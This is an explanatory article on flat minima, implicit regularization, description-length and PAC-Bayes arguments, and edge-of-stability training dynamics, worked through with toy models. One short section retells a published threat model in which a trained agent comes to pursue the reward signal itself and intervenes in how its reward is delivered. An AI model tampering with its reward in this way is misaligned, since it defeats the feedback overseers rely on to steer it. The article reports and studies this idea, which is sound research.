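# Flat minima, implicit regularization and whether flatness amounts to simplicity

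## What are flat minima, implicit regularization and simplicity?

A flat minimum is a setting of a neural network's parameters that fits the training data well and continues to do so when the parameters change slightly. A sharp minimum may fit equally well, but a small change in the parameters makes the fit much worse. Implicit regularization is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some good fits rather than others, even though the quantity it minimizes doesn't favor any of them. Researchers have connected both ideas to simplicity because trained networks often do well on new data, and the traditional explanation for such success is that the fitted rule is simple. The strength of the connection depends on which of the several definitions of "flat" and "simple" is used.

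### Training and its many perfect fits

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the ingredients of training: an architecture, which fixes the form of the function; a dataset; an objective that measures performance on the dataset; and a learning rule. The objective is usually a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the desired ones. The usual learning rule is some version of gradient descent. It computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest and takes a small step the opposite way:

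θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a random batch of the data, which takes less computation than using all the data but makes the path noisy.

An overparameterized network has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data, so it can fit the data in many ways. Each data point imposes one equation on the parameters, which normally removes one dimension of freedom. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves that for a smooth network with one output, n parameters and d data points (n larger than d), the perfect fits, if there are any, form a smooth surface of n − d dimensions, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. A network with a million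 parameters and 50,000 training examples would then have a 950,000-dimensional surface of perfect fits, and training stops on or near it.

This picture fits an image classifier trained to zero error better than it fits the largest current systems. Simon and colleagues describe modern networks as having hundreds of billions of parameters and training on trillions of tokens (word fragments), and Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, notes that large language models are in many cases not overparameterized. Such a model can still have many parameter settings with nearly equal loss, but Cooper's theorem does not describe those settings.

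### Implicit regularization

Models that fit the same training data perfectly can make different predictions on new inputs. For example, suppose a linear model with two weights, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is trained on a single example with input (1, 1) and target 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit it perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3). But for the new input (1, 0), these three pairs of weights give predictions of 1, 2 and 5.

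The textbook way to choose among them is explicit regularization, which adds to the loss a penalty on something undesirable, such as the size of the weights. But gradient descent arrives at a particular fit even without a penalty. The gradient of the squared error in this example always lies along the input (1, 1), so a run that starts at (0, 0) raises both weights by equal amounts and stops at (1, 1). *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) gives the general rule for linear regression, which is that training converges to the perfect fit nearest to its starting point. When training starts at zero, that is the fit with the smallest weights.

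A different procedure can give a different answer. One that adjusted w₁ as far as it would go before changing w₂ would stop at (2, 0). The procedure matters in a similar way in classification, where *Understanding the Implicit Regularization of Gradient Descent in Over-parameterized Models* (2025) contrasts gradient descent with coordinate descent, which changes one parameter at a time. Both end at a boundary far from the training examples, but the distance is measured in a different norm for each.

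Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, give implicit regularization a testable definition. They look for a penalty R such that explicitly minimizing L + R gives the same network as the actual procedure, which minimizes only L. When training is stopped early, they recover a penalty on the squared size of the weights, as theory predicts. They also point out that rigorous analysis mostly covers simple settings, such as linear or shallow networks, and that researchers hope it extends to the networks people use but still need to check this.

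Researchers disagree about how much the training procedure contributes to good generalization. Vardi writes that most solutions that fit the training data generalize badly, so something about gradient descent must lead it to those that generalize well. Wilson holds that solutions that generalize well occupy far more volume in parameter space than those that don't, so the particular properties of SGD are not necessary for good generalization. The two claims are compatible if Vardi is counting distinct solutions and Wilson is weighting each by its volume. On either view, something other than the loss determines which solution training reaches. Such influences, whether from the architecture, the data or the optimizer, are called inductive bias. Quintin, in a roundup of papers on the forum LessWrong, explains that inductive bias matters because it determines how a model behaves beyond the data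 when the data leave it under-specified.

### An example with two parameters

A very small model is enough to show what flatness is. Let the output for input x be a·b·x, with parameters a and b, and let the only data point be x = 1 with target 1. The loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

Every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss. The positive pairs form a hyperbola through (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). They all give the same function, since the output is always x.

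The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the loss curves around a point. Differentiating twice gives b² for a alone, a² for b alone and 2ab − 1 for the mixed term, which equals 1 wherever ab = 1. At a perfect fit the Hessian is therefore

[[b², 1], [1, a²]]

The Hessian's determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0 and its trace (the sum of the diagonal) is a² + b², so its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to the direction along the curve of perfect fits, where the loss does not change, and a² + b² corresponds to the direction perpendicular to the curve. This agrees with Cooper's general result that the Hessian at a perfect fit has one positive eigenvalue per data point and zeros for the rest.

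Sharpness usually means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Adding 0.1 to b at the first point raises the output for x = 1 from 1 to 1.1, with a loss of 0.005. The same change at the second point doubles the output, with a loss of 0.5.

Researchers still study this toy model. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) analyzes this loss, and Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, analyzes any loss that depends on two parameters only through their product. For any such loss, sharpness at a minimum is the curvature of the loss with respect to the product, multiplied by a² + b², and it has no upper limit along the curve of minima.

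Gan's equations also show which perfect fit gradient descent reaches. Each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², a factor very close to 1 when η is small, so this difference barely changes during training. A run from (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 1), the flattest perfect fit. A run from (10, 0) ends very near (10, 0.1). The loss has no term that distinguishes the two endpoints, and with small steps the starting point determines which one gradient descent reaches.

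### Three measures of flatness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that flatness has slightly different meanings in different works, and they define three. With a single parameter, all three can be seen on a plot of the loss curve. The first is the width of the valley at a fixed height slightly above the minimum. The second is how tightly the curve bends at the minimum. The third is how high the curve rises within a fixed distance of the minimum.

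The oldest of these is the volume of the low-loss region. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter space where the error stays approximately constant, and they argued from description length that such minima correspond to "simple" networks. In Dinh and colleagues' version, flatness is the volume of the largest connected set around the minimum in which the loss stays within a chosen tolerance ε of its minimum value. For the a·b model, this set is a band around the hyperbola, broad near (1, 1) and thin near (10, 0.1). The band extends forever in both directions and has infinite area, so all the perfect fits with positive a and b lie in the same region and have the same infinite volume.

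Most theoretical work measures flatness by curvature. The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a million eigenvalues, and researchers usually reduce them to the largest one or to their sum, the trace. In the a·b model the two are equal because the other eigenvalue is zero. In general they can rank minima differently. A minimum with eigenvalues 10, 0 and 0 has a larger maximum than one with eigenvalues 4, 4 and 4, but a smaller sum. Wilson instead uses effective dimensionality, the sum of λ/(λ + α) over the eigenvalues λ for a chosen constant α, which roughly counts the steep directions. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization* (2026) first rescales the Hessian to the magnitudes of the parameters, because the ordinary Hessian depends on how the network is parameterized.

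The third measure is the largest rise in loss within a small ball around the solution. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar and colleagues, 2016) used a measure of this kind because computing Hessian eigenvalues for large networks took too much computation, whereas searching a small neighbourhood for its highest loss was feasible. Dinh and colleagues divide the rise by one plus the loss at the minimum, which changes nothing when that loss is zero. For a small radius r, the largest rise is about half the largest eigenvalue times r², so this measure usually agrees with the second at close range. The two can differ over larger distances, where the curvature at the minimum no longer describes the shape of the loss surface.

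| Perfect fit (a, b) | Output for input x | Largest eigenvalue | Worst loss rise within distance 0.1 | Shortest move that raises the loss by 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | x | 2 | 0.011 | 0.097 |
| (2, 0.5) | x | 4.25 | 0.022 | 0.068 |
| (10, 0.1) | x | 100.01 | 0.50 | 0.014 |

The best-known objection to flatness comes from the identical entries in the second column. Dinh and colleagues raised it for real networks, where rescaling the parameters can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes.

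### What "simple" can mean

At least five properties go by the name of simplicity in this literature.

- Short description: a few bits are enough to state the function in some chosen code. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, is the purest version.
- Small norm: the parameters, written as one long vector, have a small length.
- Low rank: a matrix in the model has few independent rows, so a few numbers determine the rest.
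- Large margin: a classifier's decision boundary lies far from the nearest training example.
- Large share of parameter space: parameters drawn at random often give this function. The probability that they do is the function prior, P(f).

Some of these measures depend only on the function, while others depend on the particular parameters that produce it. Kolmogorov complexity and P(f), as defined here, are the same for (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) because both pairs give the same function, but the norm is different. The squared norm is a² + b², which in this model is also the sharpness, so the flattest fit is also the one with the smallest norm. This isn't true of every model. In the linear example with weights w₁ and w₂, the Hessian is the same at every perfect fit, with eigenvalues 0 and 2. The solutions (1, 1) and (5, −3) are therefore equally flat, even though they have different norms and give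 different predictions on new inputs.

### Why the choice among fits matters

The same ambiguity can arise over what a trained agent pursues. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that has to infer its goal from the rewards it receives. In their example, as The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* retells it, a box displays a number for how good the world is, and a camera passes that number to the agent as its reward. Reward could track the state of the world that the box reports (the world-state hypothesis) or the number that arrives through the camera (the signal hypothesis). The two hypotheses fit past rewards equally well, and they imply different rewards only when something gets between the box and the camera, such as a sheet of paper with a different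 number on it. If training produces an agent that acts on one of them, fit to the data cannot explain why. Anyone who predicts that it will be the simpler one has to say which of the five meanings of simplicity they are using, and why gradient descent would favour simplicity in that sense.

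## Why was a flat minimum thought to be a simple one?

In the original argument, a simple network is one with a short description. Weights are real numbers, and writing one out exactly could take infinitely many digits. But if a network works just as well with rounded weights, the description can leave out the digits that were rounded off. Coarse rounding does little harm at a flat minimum, so a network there takes fewer bits to describe than one at a sharp minimum.

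### The cost of sending a network

Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best model is the one that minimizes the combined length of the model's description and the data's description given the model. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, explain it with a sender and a receiver. Both have the inputs and know the network's architecture, but only the sender has the correct outputs. The sender trains the network and transmits its weights, followed by the network's error on each training example. The receiver runs the network and uses the errors to recover the correct outputs. A better fit means the errors take fewer bits to send, but the weights may take more.

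The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a probability for every item that might be sent, and an item with probability p then takes −log₂ p bits. If they use a Gaussian (bell curve) of fixed width for the errors, the number of bits for an error grows with its square, so ordinary squared-error training already shortens that part of the message. If they use a fixed Gaussian for the weights, the number of bits grows with the squares of the weights, and minimizing it is weight decay, a common form of explicit regularization. Hinton and van Camp objected that weight decay assumes the same fine precision for every weight, which is "a terrible waste of bits" when some weights barely affect the predictions.

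Suppose instead that each weight has its own precision. Both parties know that a weight lies between −8 and 8, and the network still works if the weight is off by at most Δw. The sender can divide the range into intervals of width 2Δw and send only the number of the interval that contains the weight, which takes log₂(16/(2Δw)) = 3 − log₂ Δw bits.

- A sharp weight with Δw = 1/128 needs one of 1,024 intervals, or 10 bits.
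- A flat weight with Δw = 1/2 needs one of 16 intervals, or 4 bits.

The range adds 3 bits to both, so they differ only in −log Δw. A network with 1,000 sharp weights takes 10,000 bits and one with 1,000 flat weights takes 4,000.

A counting argument connects short descriptions to good predictions. At most 2^4000 networks can be described by 4,000-bit messages. Each matches 10,000 coin-flip labels with probability 2^−10000, so the chance that at least one does is no more than 2^−6000. A 4,000-bit network that fits 10,000 labels has therefore almost certainly found a real pattern, while a 10,000-bit network might just have memorized them. The argument works only if the sender and receiver agree on the code before they see the labels, since otherwise they could give any network a one-bit name.

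### Noisy weights

Hinton and van Camp let training choose the precision of each weight. They replaced the weight with a Gaussian distribution Q, which has a mean and a spread, and trained both to minimize the expected length of the message. A noisy weight looks expensive to send, but they showed that it is cheap:

1. The sender uses random bits to draw a precise value w from Q, and transmits it with a code based on an agreed prior distribution P. This costs −log P(w), plus a large constant because w is so precise.
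2. The sender transmits the errors that the network makes with these values.
3. The receiver, who now has the correct outputs, repeats the training, recovers Q and works out which random bits the sender used. Those bits have arrived for free, so −log Q(w) and the same constant come off the bill.

The average net cost is the expectation of log(Q(w)/P(w)) under Q. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), a standard measure of how far Q departs from P. If P has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cost is

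KL(Q‖P) = −ln σ + (σ² + μ² − 1)/2

in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The term −ln σ is the precision cost again, with σ in the place of Δw. At μ = 0, a weight with σ = 1 costs nothing and one with σ = 1/64 costs about 5.3 bits. The μ² term is weight decay.

They tried the method on predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules, with 105 training examples and a network of 521 weights. On a scale where guessing the average scores 1, the error on new molecules was 0.286, against 0.967 for the same network without noise or penalty. Carefully tuned weight decay reached 0.317, so most of the gain came from limiting the weights in some way rather than from giving each its own precision. The network with the shortest total description had equal weights except for the output bias, and it predicted no better than guessing the average. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for MDL or for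 their way of describing weights. They got the useful networks by counting only 5 percent of the weights' description length at first and raising that share in stages.

### Searching for a large box

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994), in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, turned the precision argument into a search for flat minima. They choose a tolerable training error and draw a box around the current weights, with edges parallel to the weight axes. Half the edge for weight i has length Δwᵢ, and all the weights can move by up to their Δwᵢ at once without pushing the error above the tolerable level. The penalty is

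B = Σ −log Δwᵢ

which is the number of bits for all the weights, up to a constant. A large box means a small B. Gradient descent then minimizes the training error plus λB, where λ sets how much error to accept in exchange for fewer bits. In a later paper, *Source Separation as a By-Product of Regularization*, they acknowledge that there is no "optimal" way to choose it in advance.

To estimate the box, they use the rate at which the network's output changes with each weight, and they impose two conditions. Moving the weights to the edge of the box must not change the output by more than a small amount, and every weight must contribute equally to that change. The second condition is what they mean by equal flatness in all directions. The less a weight influences the output, the longer the box's edge is in that weight's direction.

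Volume alone is not enough, because the output can change more within one box than within another of the same volume. If a change in either of two weights changes the output by an equal amount, the output can change by 0.2 within a box with Δw = (0.1, 0.1) and by 1.01 within a box with Δw = (1, 0.01), although both boxes have the same volume and so the same B. For a given volume, the output changes least when the weights contribute equally to the change. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber add that this equal division minimizes the expected description length of the box's centre, and that the first condition alone would amount to ordinary sensitivity reduction.

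For a network with one output o, the two conditions reduce B to Σ log|∂o/∂wᵢ| plus a constant. Halving the output's sensitivity to a weight therefore saves one bit, however small the sensitivity already is. As a result, the method tends to remove weights that barely affect the output.

In their main test, a network had to decide whether a point in the plane lay to the right or left of zero. It learned from 200 training points, with 5 percent of the labels flipped and some noise in the positions. Because of the noise, even the best possible rule gets 9.27 percent of points wrong. They trained ten pairs of networks, each pair from the same initial weights, and tested them on 120,000 points.

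| | Flat minimum search | Ordinary backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean squared error on test points | 0.181 to 0.195 | 0.213 to 0.223 |
| Misclassification above the 9.27 percent floor, in percentage points | 0.00 to 0.25 | 1.10 to 1.37 |

Ordinary backpropagation (gradient descent on the training error alone) kept adjusting the weights to fit the mislabelled points. Flat minimum search ended with one working hidden unit, which received the horizontal coordinate through a weight of 30 or −30. The vertical coordinate had no influence, and the other hidden units had outputs near zero. This is about as simple as a network for the task can be, but its weights are not small. A unit with a weight of 30 switches almost abruptly at zero, and would behave nearly the same with a weight of 25 or 35. The minimum is flat because the unit is saturated, whereas weight decay would reduce the weight.

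The experiment supports the claim that a search for flatness can find a simple network when a simple rule exists. It doesn't show that the flat minima that ordinary training reaches are simple, and the method was compared with a network left to overfit. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also compared their method with weight decay and a pruning method in predicting the German stock index, and reported results up to 63 percent better than the best competitor, on test sets of 68 to 100 examples.

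### The PAC-Bayes version

MDL recommends short descriptions but does not by itself give a number for the error on new data. PAC-Bayes theory does ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). Choose a prior P over weights before seeing the data, and let Q be any spread of weights chosen afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples,

error(Q) ≤ training error(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))]

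where error(Q) is the average error of networks drawn from Q. The divergence is Hinton and van Camp's message cost. A narrow Q makes it large. A wide Q makes it smaller, but at a sharp minimum many of the networks drawn from a wide Q would fit badly. Only at a flat minimum can Q be wide and the training error low, which is why *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, treats PAC-Bayes as the rigorous counterpart of the intuition about flat minima.

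For years, bounds on the error of large networks were vacuous, meaning that they allowed an error of 100 percent or more. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained bounds below 100 percent for networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights, trained by SGD to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They centred P on the random initial weights. Starting from the trained weights, they adjusted Q, with a separate spread for each weight, to make a version of this bound as low as possible. Across six architectures, the bounds were between 16.1 and 22.3 percent, while the actual error on new images was about 3 percent.

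Their divergences also make sense as message lengths. For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, far fewer than the 55,000 bits that 55,000 binary labels can hold. When they trained a network of the same architecture on random labels, which it could only memorize, the divergence was 201,131 nats, or about 290,000 bits, and the bound was vacuous.

Even so, a bound of 16 percent does not explain why the error is as low as 3 percent, and it applies to a network that redraws its weights each time it is used. Dziugaite and Roy showed that a large region of good weights surrounds the SGD solution, but they left open whether SGD finds such regions because they are flat.

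Later bounds cover much larger models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) cites a 2022 bound of 40.9 percent on the error of an image classifier for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports non-vacuous bounds for language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Many of these works drop the Gaussian spread and instead round and compress a single network, so the length of the compressed file replaces the divergence. Flatness still matters because it determines how coarsely one can round. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) show this trade-off explicitly, since using fewer bits per weight lowers the complexity term of their bound but the rounding raises the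 loss. They find that, at a fixed number of bits, the loss rises less in larger language models.

The tightest results are for fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained guarantees within 6 to 11 percent of the measured accuracy of billion-parameter models. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, study models that check other models' outputs for safety. In one example, the adjustment to an eight-billion-parameter model consists of 32 two-bit numbers and a 16-bit scale, or 80 bits in total. The original model adds nothing to the count because both parties already have it. The 80 bits measure how much fine-tuning changed the model, but the resulting function may still be very complicated.

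### What the argument assumes

Every version of the argument needs a code or a prior, and the choice can decide which network counts as simple. Take a model with two parameters, a and b, and output a·b·x. If the output at x = 1 may change by 0.1, half of it from each parameter, the tolerances for a and b are about 0.05 and 0.05 at (a, b) = (1, 1), and 0.5 and 0.005 at (10, 0.1). Their product is the same, so B is about 8.6 bits at both points, even though the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 50 times greater at the second. A Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 does separate the points, but its centre determines which one counts as simpler. If the prior is centred at (0, 0), the point (10, 0.1) takes about 71 more bits than (1, 1) because it is farther from the centre. If the prior is centred on the starting point of training, as in Dziugaite and Roy's method, and that point is (10,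 0), then (1, 1) takes about 59 more bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber count it as an advantage that their method needs no "good" prior over weights, but measuring bits by the volume of a box in effect treats equal volumes of weight space as equally likely.

−log Δw is the description length of a weight in one code, and another code may be shorter. A minimum that requires a weight to equal 1/3 to thirty decimal places is extremely sharp, yet "1/3" is a short description of that weight. A flat minimum therefore has a short description in the −log Δw code, but a sharp minimum need not be complex. Ollivier and Blier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, found that noisy-weight codes compressed training data surprisingly poorly, even though the networks were trained to minimize exactly that length. Incremental codes, in which the receiver keeps retraining the network on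 the data received so far, compressed the data much better.

The argument also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rewriting the same network in other parameters changes the tolerances, and the reparameterization objection builds on this. Even in fixed coordinates, a box with edges along the weight axes fits badly into a long diagonal valley, where the weights can move far only if they move together.

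Finally, the usual formulas assume that the loss curves upward in every direction. Moving the parameters by Δ along a direction with curvature h raises the loss by about ½hΔ². Tolerating a rise of ε therefore allows a precision of Δ = √(2ε/h), and the description length −log Δ equals ½ log h plus a constant. When h = 0, this formula gives an impossible length of minus infinity. The a·b model has a direction with zero curvature at every perfect fit, and overparameterized networks have many. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, point out that classical MDL, including Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's use of it, assumes there are no such directions. They derive a code for neural networks that uses the learning coefficient instead of curvature.

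## Why does gradient descent end up in flat regions, and does it always?

The description-length argument gives a reason to want a flat minimum, but it doesn't explain why training would reach one. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had to add a flatness penalty to the loss. Ordinary gradient descent has no such penalty, but its step size limits how sharp a solution can be. In SGD, the randomness of the batches also moves the parameters among equally good fits, often toward flatter ones. In a model solved in 2026, however, it can also move them toward sharper ones.

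### Step size puts a ceiling on sharpness

Near a minimum, the loss along any one direction is roughly a parabola, ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. Its slope is λx, so a gradient step gives

x_new = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means λ < 2/η. If λ is larger, every step jumps across the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. With many parameters, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so gradient descent is stable at a minimum only if the largest eigenvalue is below 2/η.

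In the a·b model, a perfect fit has sharpness a² + b², so a step size of η = 0.1 makes every fit with a² + b² above 20 unstable. The stable fits have a between about 0.22 and 4.47, so the fit at (10, 0.1) is unstable. A run that starts nearby, at (10, 0.101), diverges, with the error ab − 1 going from 0.01 to −0.09, 0.81, −7.3 and 62.

A run that starts only slightly above the ceiling can still converge. Suppose it starts at (5, 0.21), next to the perfect fit (5, 0.2), which has a sharpness of 25.04. At first the error grows by about half with each step, and the loss climbs from 0.001 to more than 8. But a² − b², which small steps barely change, shrinks noticeably when the error is large. After about 17 steps the run settles near (3.57, 0.28), where the sharpness is 12.8. Researchers call this kind of jump to a flatter region a catapult.

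The ceiling excludes sharp fits but doesn't push gradient descent toward any particular one of the rest. With η = 0.1, both (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) are stable, and a run that starts close to either one stays there.

### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness throughout training with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step. Sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η, a tendency they call progressive sharpening. Once it reached 2/η, it hovered at or just above that value. The loss then went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They named this regime the edge of stability.

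When they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with steps too small for the ceiling to matter, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the ceiling throughout, gradient descent would need a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of η = 0.16, which puts the ceiling at 12.5, training took 329 steps.

In another experiment they trained a network with a ceiling of 200 until its sharpness reached that value, then reduced the step size to raise the ceiling to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new ceiling. So training had been pushing the network toward sharper regions, and only the step size had held it back. The ceiling also depends on the optimizer. With momentum, each step repeats part of the previous one. If that part is 90 percent, the ceiling is 3.8/η for Polyak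 momentum and about 1.36/η for Nesterov momentum. In their tests of both forms, the sharpness rose to the corresponding ceiling.

This complicates the link between flatness and simplicity. If two runs of the same network on the same data end with sharpness 200 and 300 because they used different step sizes, the difference in sharpness does not necessarily mean that one run learned a simpler function. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharpness is connected to generalization.

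They found the pattern in many architectures and tasks, including a small language model, though sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, sharpness typically falls again at the end of training. They could not explain why progressive sharpening happens.

### Why training doesn't diverge

If the loss were exactly a parabola, any run whose sharpness crossed the ceiling would diverge. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why neural networks usually don't. In a simplified picture, the parameters bounce between the walls of a valley that narrows as its floor descends. At a distance x from the floor, the loss is about L + ½Sx², where L and S are the loss and the sharpness on the floor. Gradient descent on this expression pushes towards lower L and also, with a weight of ½x², towards lower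 S. The push towards lower S is negligible while the bouncing is slight, but when the bouncing is strong, it moves the parameters to a wider part of the valley.

They turn this into two equations. Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, α the rate at which descending the loss raises the sharpness, and β the squared length of the sharpness's gradient. Then, approximately,

x_new = −(1 + ηy)x

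y_new = y + η(α − ½βx²)

While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηα per step. Once y is positive, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall, and once it is below the ceiling, x shrinks and the cycle begins again. After a change of variables, the equations for x and y become those of a classic predator-prey model, in which the two populations also rise and fall in cycles.

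Averaged over the cycles, gradient descent minimizes the loss under the constraint that sharpness is at most 2/η. Damian and colleagues prove that it stays close to this constrained path for a while, assuming that α is positive and only one eigenvalue is at 2/η.

The a·b model has the self-correction but almost no progressive sharpening. The gradient is zero on the curve of perfect fits, so nothing pushes the sharpness back up, and the run from (5, 0.21) stops at a sharpness of 12.8 instead of returning to 20. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that the sharpness of matrix factorization and other well-understood models often ends farther below the ceiling than that of neural networks. They constructed a simple function whose sharpness ends just below the ceiling, as it does in real networks.

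Large networks usually have several eigenvalues at the ceiling at once, and the interactions among them are often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid this problem by following only the average path. For one eigenvalue, the averaged parameters w move according to

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where σ² is the variance of the bouncing. This is gradient descent on the loss plus a penalty on sharpness. The strength of the penalty follows from the observation that sharpness stays at 2/η. The upward push and the downward push must cancel, so σ² = 2α/β. The same flow has a geometric description: take the gradient of the loss and remove the part that would change the sharpness.

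The derivation is informal, but the predictions are accurate. Cohen and colleagues trained an image-classifying transformer with η = 0.01, and its sharpness reached the ceiling of 200 after about 2,900 steps. After that, the parameters stayed close to the central flow while moving steadily farther from the path of ordinary smooth descent. The same method shows that RMSProp, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes to the gradients, also steers toward regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps.

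### What changes with small batches

Most training uses SGD, and there the sharpness of the full loss usually stays below 2/η. The smaller the batches, the lower it stays. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different quantity that does settle at 2/η, which they call batch sharpness:

average of g_BᵀH_B g_B, divided by the average of ‖g_B‖²

Here g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a single batch. Batch sharpness measures how strongly the loss surfaces of individual batches curve in the directions in which SGD steps. In the experiments it settled at 2/η for every batch size, while the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian settled lower.

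To check which of the two quantities limits training, they increased the step size or shrank the batches partway through. The loss spiked, even though the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian was below both the old and the new ceiling. When they replaced the batches with full-data gradients plus Gaussian noise, the eigenvalue no longer stayed well below 2/η, so randomness alone does not explain why SGD finds flatter solutions. They argue that the variation in curvature from batch to batch is what matters. They tested only image classification and did not study momentum or adaptive optimizers.

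Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extend the self-stabilization equations to SGD and derive how far below the ceiling the sharpness settles. Gradient noise with variance σ_u² in the steepest direction adds η²σ_u² to the average of x² at each step. For x² to stay at its balance value of 2α/β, the factor (1 + ηy)² has to remove that much again. Solving for y gives

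gap below 2/η = ηβσ_u²/(4α)

Smaller batches have noisier gradients and therefore a larger gap. With full batches, the noise and the gap are both zero. They report quantitative agreement with experiments on three kinds of image classifier.

The formula is hard to reconcile with some of the earlier results. If α and β stayed the same, the gap would be roughly inversely proportional to the batch size, but Andreyev and Beneventano found no such power law. This might only mean that α and β differ between runs. The experiments with Gaussian noise are a bigger problem, because the formula depends on the variance of the gradient noise and not on how the curvature varies between batches. Gaussian noise with enough variance in the steepest direction should therefore also lower the sharpness.

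### Batch noise as a penalty

Well below the ceiling there is no bouncing to reduce the sharpness, but finite steps still have a small effect. A smooth descent for a time η would end at about θ − η∇L + ½η²H∇L, where H is the Hessian, while a gradient step ends at θ − η∇L. Since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, a smooth descent on

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

ends where the gradient step does, up to terms of order η³. Gradient descent with small steps therefore behaves as if it also penalized the squared gradient.

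In 2021 Smith and colleagues extended this analysis to SGD. In the form used by Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, SGD behaves as if it minimized

L + (η/4) × average of ‖∇L_B‖²

where L_B is the loss on a batch. The average squared batch gradient is the squared full gradient plus the variance among batches. At a minimum the full gradient is zero, so only the variance remains, and the penalty favours minima where the batches agree.

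This analysis has two limits. First, if the network fits every example exactly, all the batch gradients are zero, so the penalty is the same at every perfect fit. The penalty can affect the path training takes to the perfect fits, but it doesn't favor one of them over another. Second, the analysis assumes small steps. In their work on central flows, Cohen and colleagues tested the full-batch version and found that it slightly improved predictions while sharpness was below the ceiling, but failed at the edge of stability.

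Noise in the labels keeps the batch gradients from vanishing. In the a·b model, suppose the target at each step is 1 + ε, where ε is fresh noise with variance s². At a perfect fit, where ab = 1, the gradient is −ε(b, a), and its squared length averages s²(a² + b²). The penalty is proportional to the sharpness, so among the fits with positive a and b it is smallest at the flattest, (1, 1).

The steps themselves also lead to a² = b². *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) shows that each SGD step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²g², where g is the derivative of the batch loss with respect to the product ab. With label noise, g keeps fluctuating even at a perfect fit, so a² − b² shrinks to zero if the steps are not too large. This is slow because the shrinkage per step is proportional to η². With η = 0.01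 and s = 1, a² − b² halves about every 7,000 steps, whereas ab gets close to its target within a few hundred.

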